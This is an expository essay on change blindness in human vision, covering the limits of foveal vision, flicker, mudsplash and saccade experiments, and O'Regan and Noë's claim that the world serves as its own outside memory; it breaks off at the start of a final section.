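# Change blindness and the claim that the world serves as its own outside memory

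## What do the eyes take in, and why is it puzzling that we seem to see so much?

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene that is easy to see once someone points it out. Psychologists began studying it in the laboratory in the 1970s as part of research on eye movements, and it became a busy field of its own in the 1990s. Philosophers of mind follow this research closely because missed changes seem to bear on how much of a scene the brain records and how much a person consciously sees. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan argued in *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception* (1992) that the brain has little need to keep a detailed picture of a scene, since the scene stays put and the eyes can go back to it. Some psychologists and philosophers agree, while others think that missed changes show much less than that.

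For example, an experimenter alternates a photograph of an airliner with a second version that is identical except that one engine, at the centre of the picture, is missing. Viewers know that there is a difference, and their only task is to find it. Enns (2008) notes in *Visual Experience and Immediate Memory* that they can still need dozens of alternations, taking ten or twenty seconds or more, to do so.

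A viewer of the photograph seems to see the whole plane at once, wings, tail and engines, and it seems to stay there while the eyes wander over it. Yet the eye supplies sharp input only from a small region at the centre of gaze, in separate instalments with gaps between them. Why does so much seem to be in view when so little comes in at any moment? And how can a viewer overlook a missing engine for twenty seconds if so much is in view?

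### What the eye delivers

Vision is sharpest in the fovea, a small patch of the retina, which is the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. The fovea covers about the central 2 degrees of the visual field. *Perception and Action in Sports*, a paper on how athletes use their eyes, compares this area to a thumbnail at arm's length.

Outside that patch, vision gets worse quickly. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) reviews the evidence. The density of cones, the receptors that serve daylight and colour vision, falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. The brain widens the imbalance by devoting a large fraction of the primary visual cortex to the centre of the field. Further out, acuity drops, colours become harder to tell apart and neighbouring shapes interfere with one another. Brightness and hue also look different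 from how they look in direct view. But peripheral vision is good at picking up motion and at telling what kind of scene is in view, such as a beach or a forest.

To get fine detail from anywhere else, the eye has to move, and it moves in jumps. A fixation is a pause on one point, such as a word in a line of print, and a saccade is the fast jump to the next point. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* puts the average fixation at 200 to 300 milliseconds and most saccades at 20 to 50, with about three saccades a second. Intoy, Mostofi and Rucci (2021) point out in *Fast and nonuniform dynamics of perisaccadic vision in the central fovea* that people shift their gaze more often than their hearts beat.

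People see very little of use during the jump itself. According to *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, the moving image blurs, the clear images just before and after the jump mask the blur, and the visual system lowers its sensitivity to contrast. At three saccades a second, the jumps take up between 6 and 15 per cent of the time a person spends looking. Blinks interrupt vision further, yet people notice almost none of these gaps.

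Beatson and colleagues think that adding up detail as the eye jumps from spot to spot cannot fully explain why we seem to see so much. A person making a peanut butter sandwich fixates the jar, the knife, the bread and her own hands, and almost nothing else in the kitchen. The rest of the room stays in her peripheral vision throughout, yet it does not seem blurred or incomplete. Scanning a whole scene would also take too long. A window a metre and a half square, seen from two metres away, spans about 40 degrees each way. Covering it with patches 2 degrees wide would take 400 fixations, or more than two minutes at three a second, yet the view seems detailed almost at once.

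Adding up successive glimpses would also require somewhere to keep the earlier ones. Psychologists distinguish two visual stores. Iconic memory is large but fades quickly after a display disappears; Enns gives about 200 milliseconds. If a grid of letters flashes up and vanishes, a viewer can for an instant still read off whichever row someone asks for. Visual working memory, which keeps visual information available for current use, lasts longer but holds only about four items on most estimates. If the viewer has to report the whole grid, she manages three or four letters. On Beatson and colleagues' reading of the evidence, what survives a saccade is three or four objects in rather abstract form, which looks much more like working memory than iconic memory.

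Researchers disagree about how rich the view seems. Visual appearance strikes Beatson and colleagues as remarkably uniform. They observe that the text around a fixated word does not look badly blurred, and that waves on the sea do not seem to fade out towards the edge of sight. Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000), in *Beyond the Grand Illusion*, disagree. They suggest fixing your gaze on something outside a window and noticing that things at the edges are harder to make out. On their account, people correctly take the world to be detailed all over, but do not take themselves to see all of it with equal clarity. If so, part of the puzzle comes from an exaggerated description of ordinary seeing, but probably not all of it, since the view still seems to hold more than a thumbnail-sized patch of sharp detail and four remembered objects.

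### Noticing a change

A change normally produces a visual transient, a brief signal of motion or flicker at the spot where it happens. When a light goes out in a house across the street, the sudden drop in brightness is the transient, and people tend to look that way. Transients draw attention, which Enns defines broadly as any influence that selects some information for more detailed processing at the expense of the rest. Someone looking for a friend's red coat at a railway station attends to red things and barely registers the timetable. The standard experiments on missed changes hide the transient or swamp it with others, so the viewer has to find the change without it.

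Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed. Noticing a change requires comparing what is there now with what was there before. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice an unexpected object in plain view while attending to something else, and noticing that object requires no such comparison.

### The reconstructionist view

The mismatch between the eye's input and the way things look is an old problem. Egan, in *Vision*, traces it to Johannes Kepler's account of the retinal image in the early seventeenth century. The image is flat, but people see depth. An object's image also changes size with its distance, but a friend walking towards us does not seem to grow. The traditional solution is that the brain builds something better from this poor and shifting input, which accounts for what people experience.

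That better version would be an internal representation, a state inside a system that stands for something and can guide what the system does. A representation can be very simple. Some cells in a frog's retina respond strongly when a small dark spot moves about in front of the animal, and the frog turns and snaps at it. The cells' activity stands, more or less, for a fly. A detailed internal model is a far more complex representation, one of a whole scene and about as detailed as the scene appears to be.

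The best-known modern version of the tradition comes from David Marr, who brought ideas from computing into the study of vision. *Visual Information Processing* describes vision as building efficient symbolic descriptions from images through three representations. The first, the primal sketch, records where brightness changes in the image and what two-dimensional patterns those changes form. The second gives the orientation and rough distance of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. The third describes the three-dimensional shapes of objects independently of viewpoint. For a mug on a table, the first contains edges and shading, the second a surface that curves away from the viewer, and the third a cylinder with a handle, which would get the same description from the other side of the table.

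Noë and colleagues call this general way of thinking reconstructionist. On this view, vision is the process by which the brain builds an accurate and detailed internal model of the surroundings from defective retinal input. The label fits Marr a little loosely, because he expected the representation of visible surfaces to be much more detailed for the fovea than for the periphery, and he thought a memory with foveal sharpness everywhere would be wasteful.

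Noë and colleagues think that many explanations in vision science rest on the same pattern of argument: experience has some feature that the signal from the retina lacks, so the brain must construct a representation that makes up the difference. Each saccade, for instance, sweeps the image of the room across the retina, but the room seems to stand still, so theorists looked for a mechanism that compensates for the eye's movement. Each eye lacks receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, but nobody sees a hole there, so many theorists supposed that the brain fills the hole in.

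Applied to the airliner, the argument is that the plane seems complete and steady, but no single fixation shows it that way, so the brain must join many fixations into one stored picture, a detailed internal model. Noë and colleagues object to the word "must". They accept that the brain may compensate in particular cases, and they mention strong evidence that it sometimes actively completes what is missing. They want theorists to show this case by case instead of assuming it.

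Many theorists also assume that activating the internal representation produces the experience of seeing, a view that O'Regan and Noë (2001) reject in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. This assumption fits naturally with the search for a neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of brain processes sufficient for a given conscious experience. One candidate is coherent oscillation, in which the activity of many neurons rises and falls together at 40 to 70 cycles a second. O'Regan and Noë answer that even a perfect correlation between these rhythms and the behavioural signs of consciousness would not explain why the rhythms should generate any experience. The search for a correlate does not strictly depend on detailed internal models, since the definition does not require the correlate to resemble a picture of the scene.

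### Storage, experience and belief

Missed changes are used as evidence in this debate, and people easily confuse three questions that the evidence might answer: what the brain stores, what the person experiences, and what the person believes about that experience.

Suppose a viewer has watched the two airliner pictures for ten seconds and still not noticed that the engine appears and disappears. Her brain may or may not hold a record of the engine from the last time it was on the screen, and she may or may not have consciously seen it then. If asked, she will probably say that she saw the whole plane, but that is a belief about her experience and could be wrong.

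Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Her brain might hold a record of the engine but never compare it with the new picture, a possibility Enns raises. Or it might form a detailed representation that never becomes available to memory or speech. Noë and colleagues allow for this, though they count change blindness as evidence against such representations. She might have seen the engine vividly and lost it when the picture changed. Or she might have seen little more than "big plane" and believe she saw the rest because each part was there when she looked at it.

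Cognitive access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. A driver who sees the light turn green can say so, infer that the car behind will want to move, and press the pedal. Access is important here because experimenters can test it most directly, having only what viewers say and do to go on. As Enns describes it, they usually infer what viewers experienced from how quickly they find a difference. If viewers find it at once, the experimenter assumes that their visual experience represented the region where it occurred, and if they take a while, that the region was not immediately accessible in their experience. This reasoning does not separate storage, access and experience. That may be harmless, but only if people never experience more than they can access, which is disputed.

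The separation also helps clarify the apparent richness of peripheral vision. Beatson and colleagues set out two broad explanations. In the first, people do not perceive rich detail in the periphery but mistakenly believe, and report, that they do. In the second, perceptual processes supply some of the missing detail, for example by extending what the fovea has just sampled or by drawing on knowledge of how familiar things look. The periphery would then really look rich, though some of what a person sees there might not match the scene. The second explanation does not imply that people store a complete copy of the scene, since Beatson and colleagues expect these processes to matter most where a person directs attention.

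## How do people come to miss large changes in plain view?

Two photographs of the same group of people are identical except that a railing behind the group has shifted. If the photographs alternate on a screen with no gap, the railing seems to jump, and people usually find a change of this kind in about a second. If a blank screen appears between the photographs each time, even for less than a tenth of a second, people take more than ten seconds on average to find the change.

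Rensink (2002) explains the difference in *Change Detection*, a review of the field. Without the blank, the railing's visual transient is the only one, or at least the strongest, so it draws attention to the railing, and attention lets the viewer see the change. With the blank, every part of the picture produces a transient as it vanishes and returns, so the railing's no longer stands out and the viewer has to search the picture item by item.

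### The flicker experiments

Rensink (2018) recalls in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen* that at a 1992 conference in Vancouver he heard a student named John Grimes report that people miss large changes to photographs made during a saccade, a rapid eye movement. Rensink later took up the problem at a Nissan-funded laboratory, partly because drivers sometimes hit things directly in front of them in good visibility. The laboratory could not afford equipment that alters a picture while the eye is moving, so he imitated the blur of a saccade with a brief blank. He hoped this would delay people in noticing the change by a second or so, but the first colleague who tried it searched for far longer.

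Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) published the results in *To See or Not to See*. For each of 48 colour photographs of real scenes, they made an altered version in which one object or area appeared, disappeared, changed colour or moved. The changes were large. For example, a prominent object might switch between blue and red.

Each picture stayed on the screen for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. The original appeared twice, then the altered version twice, and the cycle repeated, so the picture switched versions every 640 milliseconds. Ten people took part in each experiment. They knew what kinds of change to expect and had six practice trials. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, which made guessing useless. If they found nothing, the trial ended after 60 seconds.

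The researchers also wanted to know whether people find changes faster in the parts of a scene that interest them. They asked five other people to describe each scene briefly. An object counted as a central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and as a marginal interest if none did.

On average, viewers needed 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find changes of marginal interest and 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find changes of central interest. For some pictures they needed more than 80 alternations (about 50 seconds). When the researchers removed the blanks, viewers needed 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds), and they no longer found central changes significantly faster.

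Viewers noticed changes to central interests sooner than marginal changes. Size does not explain the difference, because the marginal changes covered over 20 per cent more of the picture on average. In one pair of examples, a background railing and a helicopter shifted by roughly the same distance, but viewers took 16.2 alternations to notice the railing's shift and 4.0 to notice the helicopter's.

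These results fit the account in terms of attention, but they also fit at least two less interesting ones. One is that viewers had too little time to commit each picture to memory. Earlier research suggested that this takes about 400 milliseconds, and each picture had lasted only 240. So in a second experiment the researchers filled the blank between identical pictures with the picture itself. Each version then stayed up for 560 milliseconds without a break, while the changes came at the same rate as before. Viewers found marginal changes slightly faster, but none of the differences from the first experiment was significant.

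A third experiment tested whether the flicker simply made things hard to see. Before each trial, a cue of one or two words appeared for three seconds. For some viewers the cue always named the part of the scene that would change, and for others it did so only half the time. Correct cues helped viewers find the change much faster. If the flicker had made objects hard to see, knowing which one to look for would not have helped much. When the cue was always correct, viewers also found marginal changes about as fast as central ones. This suggests that striking colours or shapes had not given the central objects their earlier advantage, since those features were still present.

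Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000) tested the memory explanation more strictly in *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*. They used the same photographs but let viewers study each original for eight seconds before the flicker began, and asked them to remember as much of it as they could. This did not help at all. I would have expected some benefit if the original problem was a lack of time.

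The researchers also varied how long the blanks lasted. Viewers found changes faster with blanks of 40 milliseconds than with the standard 80, though still more slowly than with no blanks. They needed about as many alternations at 160 milliseconds as at 80, and somewhat more at 320, at least for marginal changes. The 40-millisecond result makes sense if noticing a change depends on transients. Cells that detect motion add up signals over roughly 100 milliseconds, so a very short blank lets the two pictures partly run together, and the transient from the changed object starts to stand out again. But the researchers acknowledged that the results across durations also fitted another explanation, that people normally have a record good enough to reveal the change and the blanks disrupt that record or its use.

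The colour of the blanks gave clearer evidence. If blanks hide changes by disrupting something, black and white blanks should hide them better than grey ones, because they make the brightness jump further, but they made no significant difference. Red blanks did make changes harder to find, but only colour changes in objects of marginal interest. This is probably because grey blanks leave a faint colour transient at the changed object, which helps guide attention there, while red blanks swamp it with colour transients of their own.

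### Mudsplashes

A blank screen covers the changed object, so it might interfere with how the brain processes that object. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) removed this possibility in *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'* by scattering a few small, high-contrast shapes over the picture at the moment of the change, like mud on a windscreen. The shapes did not cover the change, yet people could still miss it. In an earlier version, *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible* (1996), the picture changed every 6.2 seconds, and each change came with six ovals or squares, each about a tenth as wide as the picture.

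In the 2000 study, Rensink and colleagues replaced the blanks in the flicker sequence with six small chequered patches, which appeared for 80 milliseconds and never covered the change. Viewers took 5.2 alternations to find marginal changes and 3.2 to find central ones. This was much faster than with blanks, but significantly slower than with no interruption.

Viewers needed about 3.8 more alternations to notice marginal changes when the patches appeared than when there was no interruption. The patches appeared twice in each alternation, so a viewer who checked one item at each appearance would have had time in that delay for about seven items, enough for the six patches and then the object that changed. The researchers assumed this rate and did not measure it, but the delay is close to what one would expect if the patches drew attention first.

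### Saccades, blinks and film cuts

Grimes had changed photographs during saccades while people studied them for a memory test. In one photograph he swapped the heads of two cowboys, and half of the observers missed it. Psychologists cited these results for decades before anyone repeated the experiment. Odegaard, Lee and colleagues (2022) did so in *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, with 21 participants in Florida and 21 in Hong Kong. They showed 100 new pictures and changed one object in half of them during a saccade. Participants had to memorise details and report any change they noticed.

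A fuller account of the project, *Change detection and saccades*, reports that participants missed the change in about half of the trials. They were more likely to miss it if they did not look back at the changed object. They were more likely to notice changes that altered the meaning of the scene or put something out of place, which resembles the advantage of central interests in the flicker experiments. In *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades*, viewers generally did better the closer they were looking to the changed region just before or after the change.

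Rensink and colleagues thought in 1997 that saccades mostly do not hide changes in any way of their own. The flicker experiments produce the same failure without an eye movement, and the blur of a saccade would swamp a transient much as a blank does. This is probably mostly right, but Ferreira, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Blanking Effect on Detecting Changes in Natural Scenes across Saccades* that earlier studies found people markedly better at detecting a change across a saccade when a blank followed the eye movement. An extra blank should not help if blanks only swamp transients.

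Blinks have a similar effect to saccades. O'Regan, Deubel, Clark and Rensink (2000) recorded people's eyes as they looked at pictures of everyday scenes, and made a large change to the picture at each blink. Many of the changes were very hard to detect. According to Rensink's review, people can miss such a change even while looking straight at the object. He adds that film editors knew about this long before psychologists did, and would use a sharp noise to make the audience blink at a cut.

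A cut from one camera position to another also hides changes. Viewers usually miss them, especially in objects that have little to do with the action. But viewers easily notice if the two leading characters swap sides across a cut, so editors have to be careful about how they arrange them.

### A replaced conversation partner

In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Simons and Levin (1998) tested whether people might notice changes more readily when interacting with a real person than when looking at pictures on a screen. An experimenter stopped a pedestrian and asked for directions. Partway through the conversation, workmen carried a door between them, and a second experimenter replaced the first behind it. *The hazards of perception*, a paper on driver education, reports that only 50 per cent of participants noticed.

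Unlike the viewers in the flicker experiments, the pedestrians did not know that anything was going to change. Rensink reports in his review that there is much more change blindness when nobody has mentioned changes beforehand. The pedestrian result is therefore weak evidence of how well people could do if they were trying, though it is better evidence of what happens in the street.

The pedestrian was surely attending to the person he was talking to, yet he missed the change. Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude from this case, and from similar failures to notice when the central actor in a film changes, that attention may be necessary but not sufficient for noticing a change. A person can attend to a stranger as someone who needs directions and take in very little about his face.

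### Searching a virtual room

A virtual room is more lifelike than a laboratory screen but less so than a real street. In *A Study of Change Blindness in Immersive Environments*, Martin, Sun and colleagues (2023) seated 22 people on a rotating stool and gave them headsets that showed a realistic living room in 3D. On each trial, one thing in the room kept changing, for example by moving, vanishing or turning into something else, and participants had 45 seconds to find and point at it.

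In 28 of the 35 trials, the object switched whenever the participant turned far enough for it to leave her view. In the other seven, it switched while in view, and a 250-millisecond grey screen hid the moment of change. Participants found 46.22 per cent of the changes overall, even though they knew something was changing. They found 61.66 per cent of the changes that happened in view, but only 39.48 per cent when the same seven changes happened out of view.

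These figures exclude trials in which participants pointed at the wrong object, and would be lower if those counted as failures. But participants had plenty of opportunity to see the changes, because on average the object had been in view for almost eleven seconds in total and had switched about five times. They did worst with simple objects more than a metre away, where they found only 21.83 per cent.

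I would expect the figure to be lower for changes out of view. A change behind someone's back gives her no transient, and she has to remember the object for as long as she looks elsewhere, whereas with the grey screen she has to remember it for only a quarter of a second. The study used a single room for these trials, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

In a second experiment, thirteen participants studied a living room and then saw a grey flash, during which an average of 6.33 things changed. They correctly picked out 2.65 of the changes on average, improving with practice from under 40 per cent in the first trials to around 60 per cent by the twentieth. Martin and colleagues attribute the low limit on performance to the small capacity of visual working memory.

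### Attention and change

Rensink and colleagues concluded in 1997 that people see an object change only when they give it focused attention. They proposed that attention moves an object into a fairly durable store, probably visual working memory, where the viewer can compare it with what comes next. New input at the same place overwrites whatever the viewer is not attending to. Having attended to the object a moment earlier does not help. Spreading attention over the whole picture does not help much either, and viewers in the flicker experiments could have done that, since they knew a change was coming. In this respect change blindness is harder to avoid than inattentional blindness, because even a little spread-out attention can be enough to notice an unexpected object.

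None of the flicker experiments measured attention directly. Rensink recalls three observations that pointed to its role: changes became easy to see without the blanks, people found changes to interesting things faster, and the long searches suggested a process that can handle very little at a time. Some independent support comes from the finding that people can monitor about four or five items at once for a change of orientation, which is close to their limit in other tasks that require attention.

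Some people may be able to sense a change without attention, though they still need attention to see it. Rensink later found that about a third of observers can feel that something is changing several seconds before they see what it is. Other researchers doubted this at first, but he thinks later experiments have tended to support him.

The 1997 paper also concluded that observers never form a complete, detailed representation of their surroundings. This is a separate claim about what the brain stores, rather than what people notice. As part of it, the paper took change blindness as evidence against a store that accumulates the contents of successive fixations. Rensink wrote in 2018 that this went too far, and that he and his coauthors should have said only that change blindness can be explained without such a store.

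## What does it mean to say that the world serves as its own outside memory?

If the brain does not combine successive fixations into one stored picture, a viewer needs another way to get information about the parts of a scene she is not looking at. In 1992, O'Regan reviewed several defects of the eye, criticised the mechanisms other theorists had proposed to correct them, and argued that the scene itself can replace the stored picture. The scene serves as an outside memory, which the viewer consults by moving her eyes or her attention. Because she can reach any part of it almost instantly, all of it seems present to her in rich detail.

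O'Regan called this impression a kind of illusion. He later dropped the word but kept the idea that the world serves as an outside memory. In *No evidence for neural filling-in* (1998), he wrote that vision is perhaps not an illusion, though it is not "pictorial" either. In their 2001 sensorimotor account, he and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that ordinary viewers are not mistaken, because they have no opinion about pictures in their brains.

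### Looking things up in a scene

O'Regan and Noë explain the idea by comparing seeing with ordinary memory. A woman at her office knows a lot about her home, but most of the time she is not thinking about it. When she thinks about the kitchen, she can recall where the kettle stands and what is on the shelves, while the bedroom stays out of her mind until she turns to it. On their account, seeing works the same way, except that the details are stored in the scene in front of her instead of in her head.

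Suppose she now wonders whether the office window is open. She moves her eyes to it, or perhaps only her attention. In the input from her eyes, the frame slides towards the centre of gaze and its edges sharpen, as normally happens when someone looks towards a window. She can then use what she has found, by saying that the window is open, inferring that the rain will get in, or getting up to close it.

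Light from the window was already reaching her retina before she wondered about it, and her visual system may have been picking out its edges and colours. O'Regan and Noë accept this, but they hold that she was not yet seeing the window, because she could not use the information for judgement or speech. They describe a driver who is deep in conversation and adjusts his speed to the car ahead without noticing that it is red. He becomes aware of the colour when he thinks about it, mentions it or lets it affect a decision. On this account, awareness comes in degrees. For example, the red of a traffic light may make a waiting driver realise that he is going to be late, even if he does not notice the colour.

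O'Regan and Noë do not always use the word "see" this strictly. They also write that people really do see the whole scene, because a flick of the eye or of attention brings up any part of it. They later draw a distinction that mostly resolves the conflict. A person is conscious of a particular feature when she is using information about it at that moment. Being visually conscious in general only requires that she be able to do this with whatever is in view. Someone searching the airliner photograph is visually conscious in general the whole time, but she may not be conscious of the engine until the end of her search.

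A person can remember a kettle after someone has thrown it away, but a scene used as outside memory holds only its present contents. When the engine vanishes from the photograph, looking again will not show that it was ever there. A viewer who relied entirely on the scene could not discover the change unless she noticed it as it happened. People in the flicker experiments usually find the change eventually, so they must retain at least something across the blank.

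### The alarm

Outside the laboratory, a visual transient usually alerts people to a change. Ordinary memory has no such signal, and O'Regan and Noë point out that nothing alerts a person who forgets a Latin noun overnight. But if a cup slides off the table in front of her, the movement makes her look. She therefore has the sense of keeping track of everything in view, which they think accounts for much of the vividness of seeing. Blanks and mudsplashes stop the transient from alerting her to the change, even though she can still consult the scene.

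The way transients draw our attention also helps to explain why we do not see what is behind us. We can look at the wall behind us by turning round, so if availability were enough for seeing, we would already see it. O'Regan and Noë answer that, unlike with things in view, blinking or moving the eyes makes no difference to the input from the wall, and no transient would draw our attention if the wall changed. Someone standing with her back to a precipice feels keenly that it is there, but its presence is much less vivid than when she faces it.

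Partly hidden objects fall in between. When a bicycle stands behind a lamp post, a small movement of the head covers one part of it and uncovers another, much as a blink makes things vanish and return. People therefore feel that they see, or almost see, the whole bicycle.

In a reply to critics published with the paper, O'Regan and Noë named the two properties "bodiliness" and "grabbiness". Bodiliness means that the perceiver's sensory input from a thing changes when she moves her body, and grabbiness means that sudden changes in the thing draw her attention. A book on the table has both properties, but a book in the next room has neither, even if she knows exactly where it is.

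### Sensorimotor contingencies

A viewer can look things up in the world only if she has some grasp of what her movements will do. Sensorimotor contingencies are the lawful ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. Some of them depend on how the eye is built. When the eyes turn, the image shifts and distorts across the retina. The image expands when a person walks forward and goes blank when she blinks. Blinking does not affect what she hears, but turning her head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

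Other laws depend on the object. A viewer sees only the side of a jug that faces her, its image shrinks as she backs away, and the light it reflects changes with the weather. Someone touching the jug can enclose much of it in one hand and feels no difference when a cloud covers the sun. O'Regan and Noë think that seeing differs from touching because the laws differ, and that the signals travelling along different nerves does not explain the difference.

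People with normal sight have known these laws for so long that they rarely notice them. O'Regan and Noë quote old reports about patients who were born with cataracts and later gained their sight. One was surprised that a round coin changed shape so much when it turned. A boy of 13 or 14 could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket.

In their most exact example, someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line. Its image falls along an arc on the curved inner surface of the eye. If she then looks at a point above the line, the image moves to a smaller arc, where the receptors are of different kinds and more thinly spread. The activity in her visual cortex also changes, from a band that is thick in the middle to a thin banana shape. Yet the line still looks straight. On the traditional view, some mechanism must correct the distortion and produce a straightened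 copy.

O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain could detect that a line is straight from what happens when the eye moves along it instead of away from it. Assume for simplicity that the line has no ends. Let S(x) be the set of receptors that the line's image stimulates when the viewer looks at a point x on the line. Every stretch of a straight line is like every other, so S(x) = S(y) for any two points x and y on it. Now let C be whatever code the brain uses for its input. The same input gives the same result, so C(S(x)) = C(S(y)), even if C completely scrambles the signals in the optic nerve. With a wavy line, the set of stimulated receptors would change as the eye followed it. The brain could therefore detect straightness by checking whether its coded input stays the same as the eye moves along the line, and nothing in the brain would need to be straight.

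Benjamin Tatler, a vision scientist, objected in a commentary printed with O'Regan and Noë's paper that a visual system using the world as its memory would still have to register that its input had stayed the same. That seems to require some trace of the earlier input. O'Regan and Noë replied that the visual system does store information from moment to moment, and to some extent from one saccade to the next, but that this information is generally unavailable to awareness and is not what the person sees. Their idea of an outside memory therefore allows for some storage in the brain.

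### MacKay's bottle

O'Regan and Noë took their main inspiration from the British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay, who asked what a blind person feels when he holds a bottle. His hand touches only parts of it, and if he keeps still, his skin soon adapts and sends very little information about it. Yet he feels a whole bottle. MacKay thought this was because the man's brain is ready for what would happen if he moved. If he slid his hand slightly, he would feel smooth glass. Further up he would feel the narrower neck, and further down the rougher paper of the label.

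MacKay thought that seeing a bottle is much the same. The viewer's nervous system is ready for a narrower shape if her eyes move up and for a white label if they move down. With a pitcher, it would also be ready for the handle to disappear behind the body and reappear as the pitcher turned.

O'Regan and Noë call this readiness mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies. It is practical knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Nobody could list all the ways a curved surface distorts as the eyes move over it, but people notice when the usual laws fail. With a new pair of glasses, for instance, the room seems to distort for a while whenever the wearer moves her head.

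To see something, a person must also be using her mastery of the relevant laws. Someone who has seen thousands of kinds of object has mastered the laws for all of them, but most of this knowledge is latent, like the office worker's knowledge of her kitchen. The person sees a bottle when the laws for bottles apply to what is in front of her and she is using them.

In their 2001 paper, O'Regan and Noë lean towards the view that a perceiver must move to use this knowledge, and they treat seeing without any movement of the eyes, body or attention as an exception. In their reply, they deny that action is necessary. The perceiver needs to know how movement would affect her input, so a paralysed person who once had control over what she saw can still see. Noë's *Precis of Action in perception* (2006) allows both readings, because he writes that what we perceive depends on what we do, or know how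 to do, or are ready to do. The weaker reading, that movement isn't required, is easier to believe, but it makes "seeing is a way of acting" harder to take literally.

### Three claims

People who say that the world is its own outside memory may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- (a) People often look at a scene again instead of storing what they need from it.
- (b) The brain builds no detailed internal model of the scene.
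- (c) Visual experience consists in the skilled exploration of the scene, and activity in internal representations does not produce it.

O'Regan and Noë write that observers generally do not bother to recreate the outside world in their minds, because they can probe the real one. They state this most plainly when discussing experiments in which people searched the same display many times without getting faster. Researchers can test the claim by recording where people look during a task, and by checking whether they look back less often when doing so takes more effort. Frequent looking would not show that people have stored nothing, since a cook may check a recipe she half remembers because checking is easy.

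The evidence for (b) has to come from tests of what people retain. O'Regan and Noë write in one sentence that there is no "re"-presentation of the world inside the brain and that the only picture or three-dimensional version "required" is the real one. These are different claims, since people may have a detailed model they don't need. People might also build a detailed model that each saccade or flicker destroys. O'Regan and Noë consider this possibility in a note and find it hard to reconcile with the mudsplash experiments and with the finding that people detect changes more easily in items of central interest.

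*The absence of representations causes inconsistence in visual perception* (Smeets and Brenner, 2001) offers a different kind of evidence for (b). If the brain combined everything it knew into one model, an object's perceived speed and position should agree, but sometimes they do not. When the background behind a moving target also moves, people misjudge the target's speed but not its position, and if they try to intercept it, they get the timing wrong but not the direction. After someone has stared at a waterfall, a nearby tree seems to drift upwards while staying at about the same height. Smeets and Brenner conclude that the visual system works out each attribute separately when it needs it. This counts against a single consistent model, but it does not rule out a detailed record, which could also be inconsistent.

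Tatler notes that people doing everyday tasks can shift their gaze by up to 140 degrees and land accurately on things that were far outside useful peripheral vision. They must have kept some record of where those things were. A rough record of the layout would be enough, so this finding is compatible with (b), but not with the idea that people store nothing.

O'Regan and Noë had cited drawings that people made of photographs from memory, which showed more of the scene than the photographs did, as evidence that seeing is more than having an image on the retina. In another of the commentaries, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick makes the related point that the drawings were still more accurate than inaccurate, although the photographs were gone. He accepts that sensorimotor contingencies matter a great deal, but thinks the case against representations works only if a representation has to be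 complete and unified.

O'Regan and Noë make claim (c) when they say that experiences are "things we do", and when they deny in their abstract that activity in internal representations generates the experience of seeing. Noë and colleagues had similarly described seeing as an activity of exploring the environment over time, and vision as a capacity of the whole animal in its surroundings.

Evidence about storage has little bearing on (c). O'Regan and Noë imagine a tiny projection room in a monkey's brain, with a screen that always shows exactly what the monkey sees. Discovering such a room would refute (b), but they argue that it would not explain how the monkey sees, because the picture would still have to play some part in what the monkey does. Conversely, someone could accept (b) and reject (c) by holding that a few sparse representations are enough to produce experience.

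To test (c), researchers would have to change the sensorimotor contingencies and see whether experience changes with them. O'Regan and Noë cite a device for blind people that turns a camera image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin, often on the back. In early trials, users mostly failed to identify objects while the camera stayed fixed, but succeeded when they could move it themselves. They also came to perceive the objects as out in front of them. Once, someone suddenly enlarged the image by changing the camera's zoom without warning a practised user. He threw back his head and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrations were on his back.

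O'Regan and Noë say that the importance of moving the camera empirically verifies their main idea. The finding fits the idea well, since the signals travel along the nerves of touch but change with movement somewhat as visual signals do. But controlling the camera may have helped the users build better representations, and those representations may have produced the experience. Paul Bach-y-Rita, who developed the device, also hesitated to say that its users saw. The users were disappointed to feel no emotion when it showed them pictures of people they loved.

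A proposed experiment on colour would be a more surprising test. A computer tracks a person's eyes and makes a patch red whenever she looks straight at it and green whenever she looks away. O'Regan and Noë predict that, after enough practice, red at the centre of her gaze and green at the edge will look like the same colour to her. They reported some early success in testing this prediction. Even if the experiment clearly succeeded, their opponents could reply that practice had changed how her brain represents colour.

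### A framework and its predictions

O'Regan and Noë call their account a general framework and do not claim that experiments can test it directly. They compare it to Michael Faraday's idea of a field of force, which gave physicists a new way to think about forces that act at a distance. They want researchers to judge the account by how many separate findings it connects and what new work it suggests.

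They give change blindness as their main example, and say that the idea of an outside memory prompted the experiments with flicker and mudsplashes. Rensink gives a different origin for the flicker method, but both accounts can be true, since O'Regan was one of his coauthors. O'Regan's earlier studies of changes during saccades had led him to the idea of an outside memory.

The psychologists Brian Scholl and Daniel Simons objected that change blindness has other possible explanations. O'Regan and Noë conceded this in their reply, but thought it striking that no other framework had predicted change blindness, apart from the similar views of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their prediction is some evidence for their account, but it mainly supports (b). If viewers have no detailed record of the first picture to compare with the second, they should miss changes whether or not experience is a kind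 of activity.

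## What does the brain keep from one glance to the next?

People who keep no record of a scene should miss changes to it, but missing a change does not show that they kept no record. A viewer may have a good record of an airliner's engine and still miss a change to it by failing to consult that record.

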